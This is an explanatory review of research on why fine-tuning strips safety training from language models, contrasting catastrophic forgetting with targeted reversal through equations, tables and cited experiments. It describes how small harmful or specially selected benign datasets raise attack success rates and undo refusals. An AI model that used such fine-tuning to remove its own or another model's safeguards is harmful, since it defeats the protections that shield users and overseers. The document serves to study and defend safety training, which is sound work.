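# Why fine-tuning removes safety training from language models: catastrophic forgetting or targeted reversal

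## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones, but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes training it on instructions paired with good answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training changes the weights only slightly. The model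 that results from post-training is called the aligned model.

Many users then fine-tune the aligned model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning is benign when the data has no harmful content, such as math problems or general question-and-answer pairs, and harmful when the data includes compliance with harmful requests. Both kinds can make a model answer requests that it used to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) needed only ten harmful examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful instruction, and they saw a smaller loss of safety after training on popular benign datasets. Researchers usually measure this loss by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

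It is puzzling that a handful of later examples can cancel safety training that may have used thousands or millions. For fine-tuning on benign data, Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Later work has developed both into fuller accounts. In the first, refusal is lost through ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which new training disturbs old learning as a side effect. In the second, the new training specifically undoes what safety training did.

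### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is much older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by round 15. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but gradually.

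The twos don't contradict the ones, and a network trained on both sets together can learn both. The problem comes from learning them in sequence with one shared set of weights. Training on the twos moves the weights to values that produce few errors on the twos, and nothing in the procedure penalizes new errors on the ones. An obvious remedy is therefore replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into later training.

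A network that answers wrongly may still have what it learned. One way to test this is to retrain the network on the old material and see how long it takes. French describes this test, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from nineteenth-century research on human memory. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, while others did not. Forgetting can therefore be either erasure, where the information behind a behavior is gone from the weights, or loss of access, where the information is still there but no longer controls the output. Papers on language models often use the term "spurious forgetting" for loss of access, from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

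Their main experiment shows how to tell the variants apart. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To find out what remained, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that second half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the drop and to 96% for those taken at the end of training. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

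The two variants can also occur in a single training run. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented biographies and then only on new people, whose answers resembled those of one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, partly recovered without the model seeing those facts again, and then slowly declined. They attribute this to fine-tuning first pushing all the old memories in one common direction, which hides them without changing their arrangement, while smaller changes, different for each fact, accumulate and do permanent harm. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, recall declined slowly, without the collapse and recovery.

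### Targeted reversal

In targeted reversal, a model loses its safety because an update specifically undoes the change made by safety training. An early version of the idea comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Working mostly with small models on artificial tasks, they found that fine-tuning usually leaves pretrained abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. A few steps of further training can remove the wrapper. If refusal is such a wrapper, the ability to write harmful text remains intact, and later training has very little to undo.

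One possibility is that the new examples themselves undo safety training by pushing against refusal, which we can call opposition by the data. Harmful fine-tuning does this openly, since every example rewards an answer where safety training rewarded a refusal. Benign data may do it less visibly. A typical instruction dataset contains thousands of requests, all answered promptly and completely, and a model may learn from it to answer every request. This is roughly the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues had in mind.

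The other possibility is reversion toward the base model, in which the model drifts back toward its earlier behavior whatever the new data contain. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this explanation and calls the tendency "elasticity". It argues that a model trained on a huge pretraining corpus and a small alignment dataset behaves like a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the soft spring does most of the stretching when the pair is pulled. Further training should likewise degrade what the model learned from the small dataset far more than what it learned from the large one. Ji and colleagues also expect a model to revert faster the more deeply developers align it.

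*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the literature in nearly the same way. It counts elasticity among the "model-centric" explanations, and the content of the fine-tuning data, or its similarity to the alignment data, among the "data-centric" ones. The distinction matters in practice because a careful user can choose better data if the data cause the loss of safety training, but filtering will not help much if the model reverts by itself.

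### Five tests

Two of the tests vary the fine-tuning. One changes its learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and length, and the other changes its data. A third test measures whether the model also loses control skills, which are skills other than safety that it learned at a similar stage from a similar amount of data. A fourth measures relearning speed, which is how much retraining it takes to restore a lost behavior compared with learning it the first time. The last test compares the internal change from fine-tuning with the internal change from safety training.

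| Test | Erasure | Loss of access | Opposition by the data | Reversion toward the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and training length | Loss grows with the distance the weights travel; gentle training does little harm | Loss can come early and abruptly; longer training on the same data may bring some of the behavior back | Loss follows how well the model fits the new examples; a low learning rate mostly delays it | Fast loss at first, leveling off near the base model's behavior |
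| Fine-tuning data | Amount and unfamiliarity matter more than whether the examples show compliance | A shared format or type of answer matters more than harmfulness | Content is decisive: examples of compliance do the damage, examples of refusal prevent it | Almost any data will do, unless they reinforce refusal |
| Control skills | Decline about as much as refusal | Decline where their answers look unlike the new ones | Survive, unless the new data contradict them as well | Skills from post-training decline; knowledge from pretraining survives |
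| Relearning speed | About as slow as the first time | Much faster than the first time | Faster than the first time, if the update only overrode refusal | Quick, but no quicker than the first time if the return is complete |
| Direction of internal change | Unrelated to the change from safety training | Often a sideways shift, though it can run backward | Backward, at least where the new data conflict with refusal | Backward along most of what post-training added |

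Some of these predictions follow more strictly from the definitions than others. The connection is loosest for loss of access, which of the four is defined mainly by what survives fine-tuning rather than by what caused the loss of safety behavior.

Fast relearning is the result that people cite most often. It counts against erasure, but not against loss of access or either form of reversal, since these all leave the underlying knowledge in place. Relearning speed also has to be compared with how fast the model first learned to refuse. That may have been quick too, because a base model already represents a great deal about harmful topics. A model that had truly returned to its base state would relearn at that original speed and no faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses this point. In its experiments, models with a longer history of alignment regained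 it faster even when all of them restarted from about the same level of safety, and the paper argues that elasticity alone does not explain this remaining difference in speed.

Every variant predicts that more training causes more loss of safety behavior, so comparing learning rates helps distinguish them only when performance on the new task stays fixed. Suppose a run with a lower learning rate learns the new task equally well, but the model keeps its refusals. This would count against opposition by the data, which holds that fitting the examples does the damage. It would also count somewhat against reversion, which predicts that the same data should cause the same drift. Erasure and loss of access can easily explain the result, because the higher learning rate could have disturbed the model more than the task required.

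The best way to distinguish targeted reversal from forgetting is to vary the fine-tuning data. Harmful examples are nearly useless for this because they directly train the model against refusal, which hides any other process. Benign data are more informative, but ordinary instruction data may also train the model to comply, so the most useful datasets are those that don't. If safety collapses on those as well, training against refusal cannot fully explain the loss.

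Comparing the loss of refusal with the loss of a control skill separates erasure from opposition, provided the control is fair. Many papers use general knowledge as the control, measured for instance by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. But models learn this knowledge in pretraining, from vastly more data, so ordinary forgetting also predicts that it will survive, since on that account recent learning from few examples is lost first. A fairer control is a skill the model learned in post-training from about as many examples as refusal. If that skill survived while refusal was lost, the difference would be much harder to explain as forgetting. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, provides another test, because it should fall along with proper refusals if the new examples push against refusing in general.

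The test of direction comes closest to the definition of reversal. Write $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ for the change that safety training made to the weights and $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ for the change that fine-tuning made afterwards. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\Delta_{\text{later}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{later}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{safe}}\rVert}$$

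The cosine between the weight changes from safety training and later fine-tuning is −1 if fine-tuning moves the weights in exactly the opposite direction. It is close to 0 if the two changes are unrelated, because unrelated directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Even a cosine of −0.1 can completely undo the safety change if the fine-tuning change is ten times as long.

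Timing complicates this measurement. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates for an unrelated task may start out perpendicular to the directions that safety depends on and then turn toward them as training continues, so measuring only the first steps could be misleading. Many researchers study activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output, rather than weights. They often measure the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and often controls whether the model refuses. But a model that refuses less will probably show a weaker signal along that direction whatever the cause, so this measurement can confirm that refusal was lost but does little to explain why.

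### Where the accounts overlap

The four variants do not all answer the same question. Erasure and loss of access describe what remains in the weights afterwards, while opposition and reversion describe how the update acted. A model can therefore lose access to its refusals because an update reversed the safety change, and both descriptions will be correct. Zheng and colleagues write in just this way. They call the loss in their biography experiment spurious forgetting, and they also say that the first 150 steps "undo" the earlier training, with the gradients of the old and new tasks pointing in opposite directions. (They support this partly with angles between the spaces in which the two updates lie. Those angles have no sign, and would look the same if the second update had reinforced the first.)

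Other authors use the terms more loosely. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, though they add that harmful examples also conflict directly with what the model learned before. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, conclude from measurements during harmful fine-tuning that generic catastrophic forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because Alssum and colleagues also expect causes beyond forgetting when the fine-tuning data are harmful. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with finding that benign data degrade safety through catastrophic forgetting, which Qi and colleagues had only offered as a possibility.

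Both explanations may also apply to a single update. Huang and colleagues split each step of fine-tuning into a "driving force", which depends on the new data, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current state. These correspond fairly well to opposition and reversion, and the mathematics allows both to be nonzero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the two more closely, hypothesizing that reversion is real but is triggered by examples whose target answers are far from what the aligned model would have said.

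Or the mixture may change with the amount of training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, on a benign instruction dataset. After 100 examples, the attack success rate had risen from 6% to 75%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples, the attack success rate was similar, at 71%, but MMLU had fallen to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues interpret the early stage as a loss of access, because in a version of the model with extra safety training they could still detect a refusal signal after the 100 examples, though a stronger signal to comply now outweighed it. They attribute the later stage to catastrophic forgetting. But the 14-point drop in MMLU after 100 examples is already substantial, so the early stage probably involved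 some ordinary forgetting too.

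## Mathematical models of how safety is lost

Researchers have expressed both explanations as equations. The simplest equation estimates how much an old skill degrades when later training changes the weights, regardless of why they change.

### The standard estimate of forgetting

Suppose a network has finished learning to refuse harmful requests, and call its weights at that point $\theta^*$. Its loss on this old task, $L_{\text{old}}$, is the quantity that training reduced, and a higher loss means worse predictions of the right answers. Later fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$. For small movements, the old loss changes by approximately

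$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)\approx g_{\text{old}}^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $g_{\text{old}}$ is the slope of the old loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The slope is zero at a minimum, so only the curvature term remains. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies this estimate to language models and shows that the rise in loss is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of the weight change. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves along the way. Ung and colleagues measured sharper curvature for two of their three safety tasks than for ordinary skills.

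Suppose a network's weights can move in only two directions, and the old loss has a curvature of 200 along the sharp direction and 2 along the flat one. A change of length 0.1 along the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.0, while the same change along the flat direction raises it by only 0.01. If a change of length 0.1 is almost entirely along the flat direction but includes a movement of 0.01 along the sharp one, the loss rises by about 0.02, roughly twice as much as for a purely flat change. Ordinary forgetting could therefore damage refusal much more than general knowledge, even if nothing in the new data opposed refusal.

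The estimate gives the same result for any change and its exact opposite, because $\Delta\theta$ enters twice and the signs cancel. Suppose safety training moved the weights by $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ and ended exactly at a minimum of the loss. The slope there is zero in every direction, so the estimated loss rises as much when the weights move back by a tenth of that distance as when they move a tenth further. The curvature of the loss therefore can't show whether fine-tuning reversed safety training or just disturbed it. If refusal depends on sharp directions, disturbing it raises the loss a lot, but the increase doesn't show which way the weights moved along those directions.

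Real training may stop short of a minimum, although Ung and colleagues checked their training losses and gradient sizes and judged their models close enough. If some slope remains, the change in the old loss again depends on the direction of the update. With a remaining slope of 1 along the flat direction, moving back by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.11, while moving forward by 0.1 lowers it by 0.09. A backward update is therefore more damaging, but that is no reason to expect the update to go backward.

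Loss is also an imperfect proxy for refusal. The estimate describes a smooth rise in loss, whereas *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses the idea of a "safety basin", a region of weights where the model stays safe, with an edge where safety collapses abruptly. The same rise in loss might barely affect safety in the middle of the basin but greatly reduce it near the edge.

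*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calculates how much damage an unrelated update should do by treating its direction as completely random. On average, such an update raises the safety loss by its squared length times the sum of all the curvatures, divided by twice the number of weights. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its safety loss has a curvature of 200 in a thousand directions and zero in all the others. A random update of length 0.1 would raise the safety loss by about 0.000001, compared with 1.0 for an update of the same length along one of the thousand curved directions. The random update would have to be a thousand times longer to do the same damage.

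Random disturbance is therefore a poor model of how fine-tuning removes refusal. Either the update changes the directions that refusal depends on more than a random disturbance would, or refusal is fragile for a reason that the random-disturbance model leaves out.

### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues attribute the fragility of safety training to the small size of the alignment dataset. Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one half, a good coding scheme can store that token in one bit. If the probability is one eighth, the scheme needs three bits. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training data, so it also shortens the code for that data.

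They then treat a trained model as a single compressor for several datasets at once. Its probabilities are an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes, and a larger model can capture longer patterns. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller amount of new data. Write $k$ for the size of $D_1$ relative to $D_2$, and $l$ for the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$. Their theorem concerns how the normalized compression rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ of the first two datasets change as the new data grow:

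$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data changes on the order of 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. The spring analogy comes from this difference.

The theorem differs most from actual fine-tuning in assuming that the model is trained on all three datasets together. In practice, users fine-tune after developers have stopped training on the earlier data, and this sequence causes catastrophic forgetting. The theorem doesn't include the learning rate, number of steps or order of training. Its only distinction between pretraining and alignment is the size of their datasets, so it should apply equally to any skill learned from a small dataset. Such skills would also be fragile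 under ordinary forgetting. A return to the base model's own answers would distinguish reversion from forgetting, but unequal rates of change don't establish that such a return occurs.

The proof also simplifies by allowing only two kinds of token and assuming that the frequencies of answers in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main theoretical limitation. They also define the normalized rate as a constant minus the compressed length relative to the original, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret a rise as damage. The factor of $k$ is the same with either sign, but the conclusion that new data harm alignment depends on which sign is right.

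The experiments can be judged separately from the theorem. One set tests "resistance", the tendency of a model to keep its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward alignment) and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Between the first and third copies of Llama-2-7B, the loss was 0.167 for inverse alignment and 0.235 for forward alignment on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, but 0.2845 and 0.2883 on safety data.

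The lower loss may mean that going backward is easier, but it could have other causes. Loss depends partly on how predictable the answers are, and an earlier copy may produce more predictable ones. A later copy has also passed through the earlier state during training and may retain much of it.

The other experiments test "rebound", the claim that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline later slowed in all the models. The same thing happened when the team used positive and negative film reviews instead. Larger models and models with more pretraining declined faster at first and more slowly later. Ji and colleagues attribute the early decline to the model's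 distance from its pretrained behavior, and the later slowing to the model having nearly returned to that behavior.

The spring analogy doesn't predict that more safety training leads to a faster loss of safety. A larger alignment dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same pull. The analogy matches the observed result only with the added assumption that the pull grows with distance from the base model.

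The speed also has a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on pretraining. The second round of data directly opposed the first, and a model with more safe training makes larger errors when it has to predict unsafe answers. Larger errors produce larger updates. Larger updates don't easily explain why the models that were safest at first ended up the least safe, so that finding is better evidence for some kind of rebound.

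*Continual Safety Alignment* avoids such open opposition by fine-tuning aligned models on benign data: 3,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions. It then measured the KL divergence of the resulting outputs from those of the base and aligned models. KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities. With the examples that produced the largest gradients, Llama-3.1-8B ended up 0.51 from the base model and 0.14 from the aligned one. With examples that produced mid-sized gradients, the distances were 0.68 and 0.06. So the high-gradient examples moved the model toward its base, as elasticity predicts, though it stayed much closer to the aligned model. The outcome also clearly depended on the choice of examples, which is hard to reconcile with a drift that happens whatever the data contain.

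### A rebound force and a driving force

Huang and colleagues combine the new data and the model's current state in one equation. In the simplest case, the model answers a harmful request with a single token, and every token counts as either a refusal or compliance. Let $S$ be the total probability of refusing. Let $a$ be the probability distribution over refusal tokens given that the model refuses, and $b$ the distribution over compliant tokens given that it complies.

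The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A step of fine-tuning raises the logits of tokens that appear in the training data and lowers the logits of tokens that the model predicted. If each logit moves independently, it changes by $\eta(p-\pi)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the token's share of the training answers, and $\pi$ is the model's current probability for the token. Huang and colleagues call this case the identity kernel.

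The next step is to find out what these changes in scores do to $S$. Refusal becomes more likely when the scores of likely refusals rise relative to those of likely compliant answers. The size of the effect is proportional to $S(1-S)$, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in score. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(a-b)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

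The driving force comes from the training data $p$, and is positive if the data resemble the model's refusals more than its compliant answers. The rebound force comes from subtracting the model's own predictions. It depends on how narrow those predictions are, which the sums of squares measure. The sum is 1 if the model always refuses with the same sentence, and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. (For this example, treat each sentence as a single token.)

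Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and, when it complies, picks one of ten answers with equal probability. Neutral data resemble its refusals and its compliant answers equally, so their driving force is zero. Opposing data consist entirely of its usual compliant answers, which gives a driving force of −0.1. The last column uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Refusals | New data | Driving force | Rebound force | Sum | Change in $S$ |
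|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | Neutral | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.0080 |
| One fixed sentence | Opposing | −0.10 | −0.89 | −0.99 | −0.0089 |
| Ten varied sentences | Neutral | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.0007 |
| Ten varied sentences | Opposing | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.0016 |

With neutral data, the model with one fixed refusal loses safety about eleven times as fast as the model with ten refusals. Opposing data increase the rate of loss by only about 11% when refusals are narrow, but more than double it when refusals are varied.

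The learning rate multiplies the whole bracket. At a rate of 0.01, every number in the last column would be ten times smaller, so ten steps would do about as much as one step at 0.1. To first order, then, changing the learning rate scales both forces equally and can't be used to distinguish them. If a lower rate protects safety even with proportionally more steps, the cause must be the terms in $\eta^2$ and higher, which this formula leaves out.

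The rebound force is one of the two terms in the prediction error $p-\pi$ and always acts together with the other, the driving force. If the training data exactly match the model's own answers, the two forces cancel and $S$ stays the same on average. The base model doesn't appear in the formula, so the formula doesn't support equating the rebound force with reversion toward the base model.

The resting point is also different. With neutral data, the rebound force reaches zero when $S\sum a_i^2=(1-S)\sum b_i^2$. In the example, this gives a refusal rate of about 9% for the model with one fixed refusal and 50% for the model with ten, regardless of how often the base model refused. (Both rates would shift as training changed the answers.) The force is better described as a tendency to even out the model's current response probabilities. Pretraining can influence it only indirectly, for instance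 through which answers are still likely.

Deeper alignment also doesn't necessarily mean a faster return. If the model with one fixed refusal refused 99% of the time instead of 90%, the rebound force would grow from 0.89 to 0.99 in size, but $S(1-S)$ would shrink from 0.09 to 0.0099, so refusal would at first fall about eight times more slowly. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues saw models return rapidly to their starting level of safety regardless of how long the safety training had lasted.

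The full theorem adds up similar terms over every position in a long answer. It also replaces the assumption of independent scores with a general kernel, a matrix of how much changing one score for one prompt changes other scores, including those for other prompts. Fine-tuning on a cooking question can affect whether the model refuses a weapons question only if the kernel links them. The rebound term then pairs the model's refusals of harmful prompts with its ordinary answers to harmless ones, so the narrowness of refusals may matter less than in the single-prompt example.

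Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow safety training with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. From narrowest to broadest, the sets used a single fixed sentence, ten stock refusals, answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. The models were equally safe before fine-tuning, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster with both kinds of fine-tuning data.

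The Alpaca result is more informative because Huang and colleagues chose that dataset to keep the driving force small. But Alpaca was probably not neutral. The researchers had already used it to teach the base models to follow instructions before safety training, so fine-tuning on it later returned the models to familiar data. Nearly all of its examples also show compliance with requests. Some of the apparent rebound could therefore come from relearning familiar data, or from the examples of compliance counteracting the safety training.

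Harmful behavior can disappear as quickly as safety does. Models that Huang and colleagues had trained on harmful advice lost most of their bad behavior after a few steps of training on good advice. A general tendency to lose whatever was learned last would produce this symmetry, but so would ordinary learning from opposing data.

The forces are too large to compute for a language model, so Huang and colleagues present their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as measurements of it. They also assume that the kernel stays fairly stable, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning on limited data than for industrial-scale training. Their theorem predicts the faster re-alignment described earlier.

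### Curvature that bends the path

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* traces the gradual turn of unrelated updates toward safety-sensitive directions to the curvature of the new task's loss. Let $g$ now stand for the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of fine-tuning, and $\nabla g$ for the curvature of that loss. If training proceeds in very small steps, the weights after time $t$ have moved by

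$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the rate and doubling the steps gives the same path. The term in $t$ gives a straight line, which the term in $t^2$ bends because the slope of the new loss changes as the weights move.

For example, in the two-direction network, let $x$ be movement along the flat direction and $y$ movement along the sharp one, and suppose the new task's loss is $-x+xy$. At the start, training pushes the weights only along $x$. But as $x$ grows, the new loss develops a slope along $y$, so training begins to push the weights along $y$ too. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by about $t$ along $x$ and $t^2/2$ along $y$.

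With the old curvatures of 2 and 200, the old loss rises by about $t^2$ from the flat direction and $25t^4$ from the sharp one. At $t=0.1$, the flat direction contributes 0.01 and the sharp one 0.0025. The contributions are equal at $t=0.2$, and by $t=0.4$ the sharp direction contributes 0.64 and the flat one 0.16. Doubling the training time multiplies the sharp contribution by 16, so damage that was barely visible can quickly dominate.

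The paper combines the requirements for this into its "Alignment Instability Condition", which has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of the curvature of the safety loss lies in a small number of sharp directions.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient of the new task has almost no component along those directions at the start.
- **Curvature coupling:** the bending term $(\nabla g)\,g$ has a substantial component along them, with a size of at least $\gamma$ after weighting by the safety curvature.

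When all three hold, the weighted movement into the sharp directions is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$ early in training. Damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with the fourth power of time. If the new task's gradient already points into the sharp directions, as it presumably does when training on harmful answers, the condition doesn't apply, and damage begins at once and grows with $t^2$.

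This argument favors ordinary forgetting over targeted reversal, because the damage requires no initial push against refusal and is a side effect of learning something else. The coupling condition also limits the size of the bend but not its sign. If the new loss in the example were $-x-xy$, the path would bend the opposite way along $y$ and do the same damage. One of these paths might run back along the change made by safety training, and the other further forward. Targeted reversal would need a reason for the path to bend backward, which the theory doesn't provide.

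The paper's claim that the loss of alignment is inevitable holds only if a model and a task meet the condition, and only for a short initial period. Nobody knows how often they meet it because, according to the paper, calculating the coupling for large models takes too much computation. The proof also does not fully support the fourth-power law. Its lower bound on the damage includes an error term proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and at very short times that term can be larger than the fourth-power term.

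The paper's experiments test a simpler quantity, an "overlap score" that measures how much of the final weight change lies in the sharp directions. Across seven datasets and two small models, ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice gave scores similar to those from openly harmful data, while benign datasets scored much lower. But the score missed 100 Alpaca examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, even though fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. The score also had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training small add-on matrices. And because the score uses only the square of the final change, it can't show whether the path to that change bent or ran backward.

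Guo and colleagues tested the assumption of sharp directions more directly, and they agree that safety depends on few directions. In their baseline model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for safety, compared with 27% of the curvature for science questions. But safety training then made the largest curvatures about 100 times smaller in most layers, leaving the aligned model in a fairly flat region. A quadratic estimate based on that region would predict much less damage than one based on the baseline model.

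Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the curvature in one weight matrix of the final layer 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues think this sharpening is what makes refusal fragile, but it could also be a result of losing refusal. They estimate curvature from the squared gradients of refusal answers, which shrink as a model becomes more certain of refusing and grow as it becomes less certain. The measured curvature would therefore fall after safety training and rise after fine-tuning even if sharpness did not contribute to the loss of refusal.

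## Experiments that vary the learning rate and length of training

Research on how training settings affect safety largely starts from a small experiment by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, on about 50,000 Alpaca examples for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They tried two learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade, which was 0.3% before fine-tuning.

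| Batch size | Approximate steps | Harmful answers at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ | Harmful answers at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at every batch size. Smaller batches usually raised that share too, but they also meant more training steps per epoch. Qi and colleagues suggested that larger, less stable updates take the model further from its safety training.

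Their optimizer keeps steps at a roughly similar size, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far each weight can move. That ceiling was 3.2 times as high for the run with the lower rate and batches of 16 as for the run with the higher rate and batches of 128, yet the first run produced fewer harmful answers (23.6% against 34.2%). Large steps may therefore do damage that distance alone doesn't explain, and the higher-order terms missing from Huang and colleagues' formula could account for it. But small batches produce noisier steps, which partly cancel out, so the first run may have moved the weights less. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the distances directly.

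Guan, Hu and colleagues, in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), fine-tuned models on small sets of Dolly examples chosen for being unusually damaging. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above $5\times10^{-5}$. With 100 such examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so smaller batches were not always worse.

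### Higher rates also teach the new task better

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$ on aligned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each trained on seven tasks, including math, medical questions, code and translation. The higher learning rate raised the attack success rate substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. It also generally produced higher accuracy on the new task.

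After training at the higher learning rate, the average attack success rate across the seven tasks was 20% for Llama 3, 19% for Qwen2.5 and 79% for Mistral. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral already answered 65.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. It lost a lot of safety even at the lower learning rate.

A higher learning rate speeds up targeted reversal as well as forgetting, so greater loss of safety at higher rates doesn't show that forgetting is the cause. In the *DataRx* experiments, the models that lost more safety had usually also learned more of the new task, as we would expect if the fine-tuning data opposed the safety training. A useful comparison has to hold fixed either performance on the new task or how far the model has moved from its starting point.

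The damage also depends on the combination of model and data, even when the training settings and number of examples are the same. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 7,168 examples from either GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or MATH, a set of harder problems. At the higher learning rate, Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 31% after GSM8K and 16% after MATH. For Qwen2.5 the order was reversed, with 16% after GSM8K and 21% after MATH.

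### Comparisons at similar task performance

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor optimization settings, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights). They trained for longer at lower learning rates so that those models wouldn't simply learn less.

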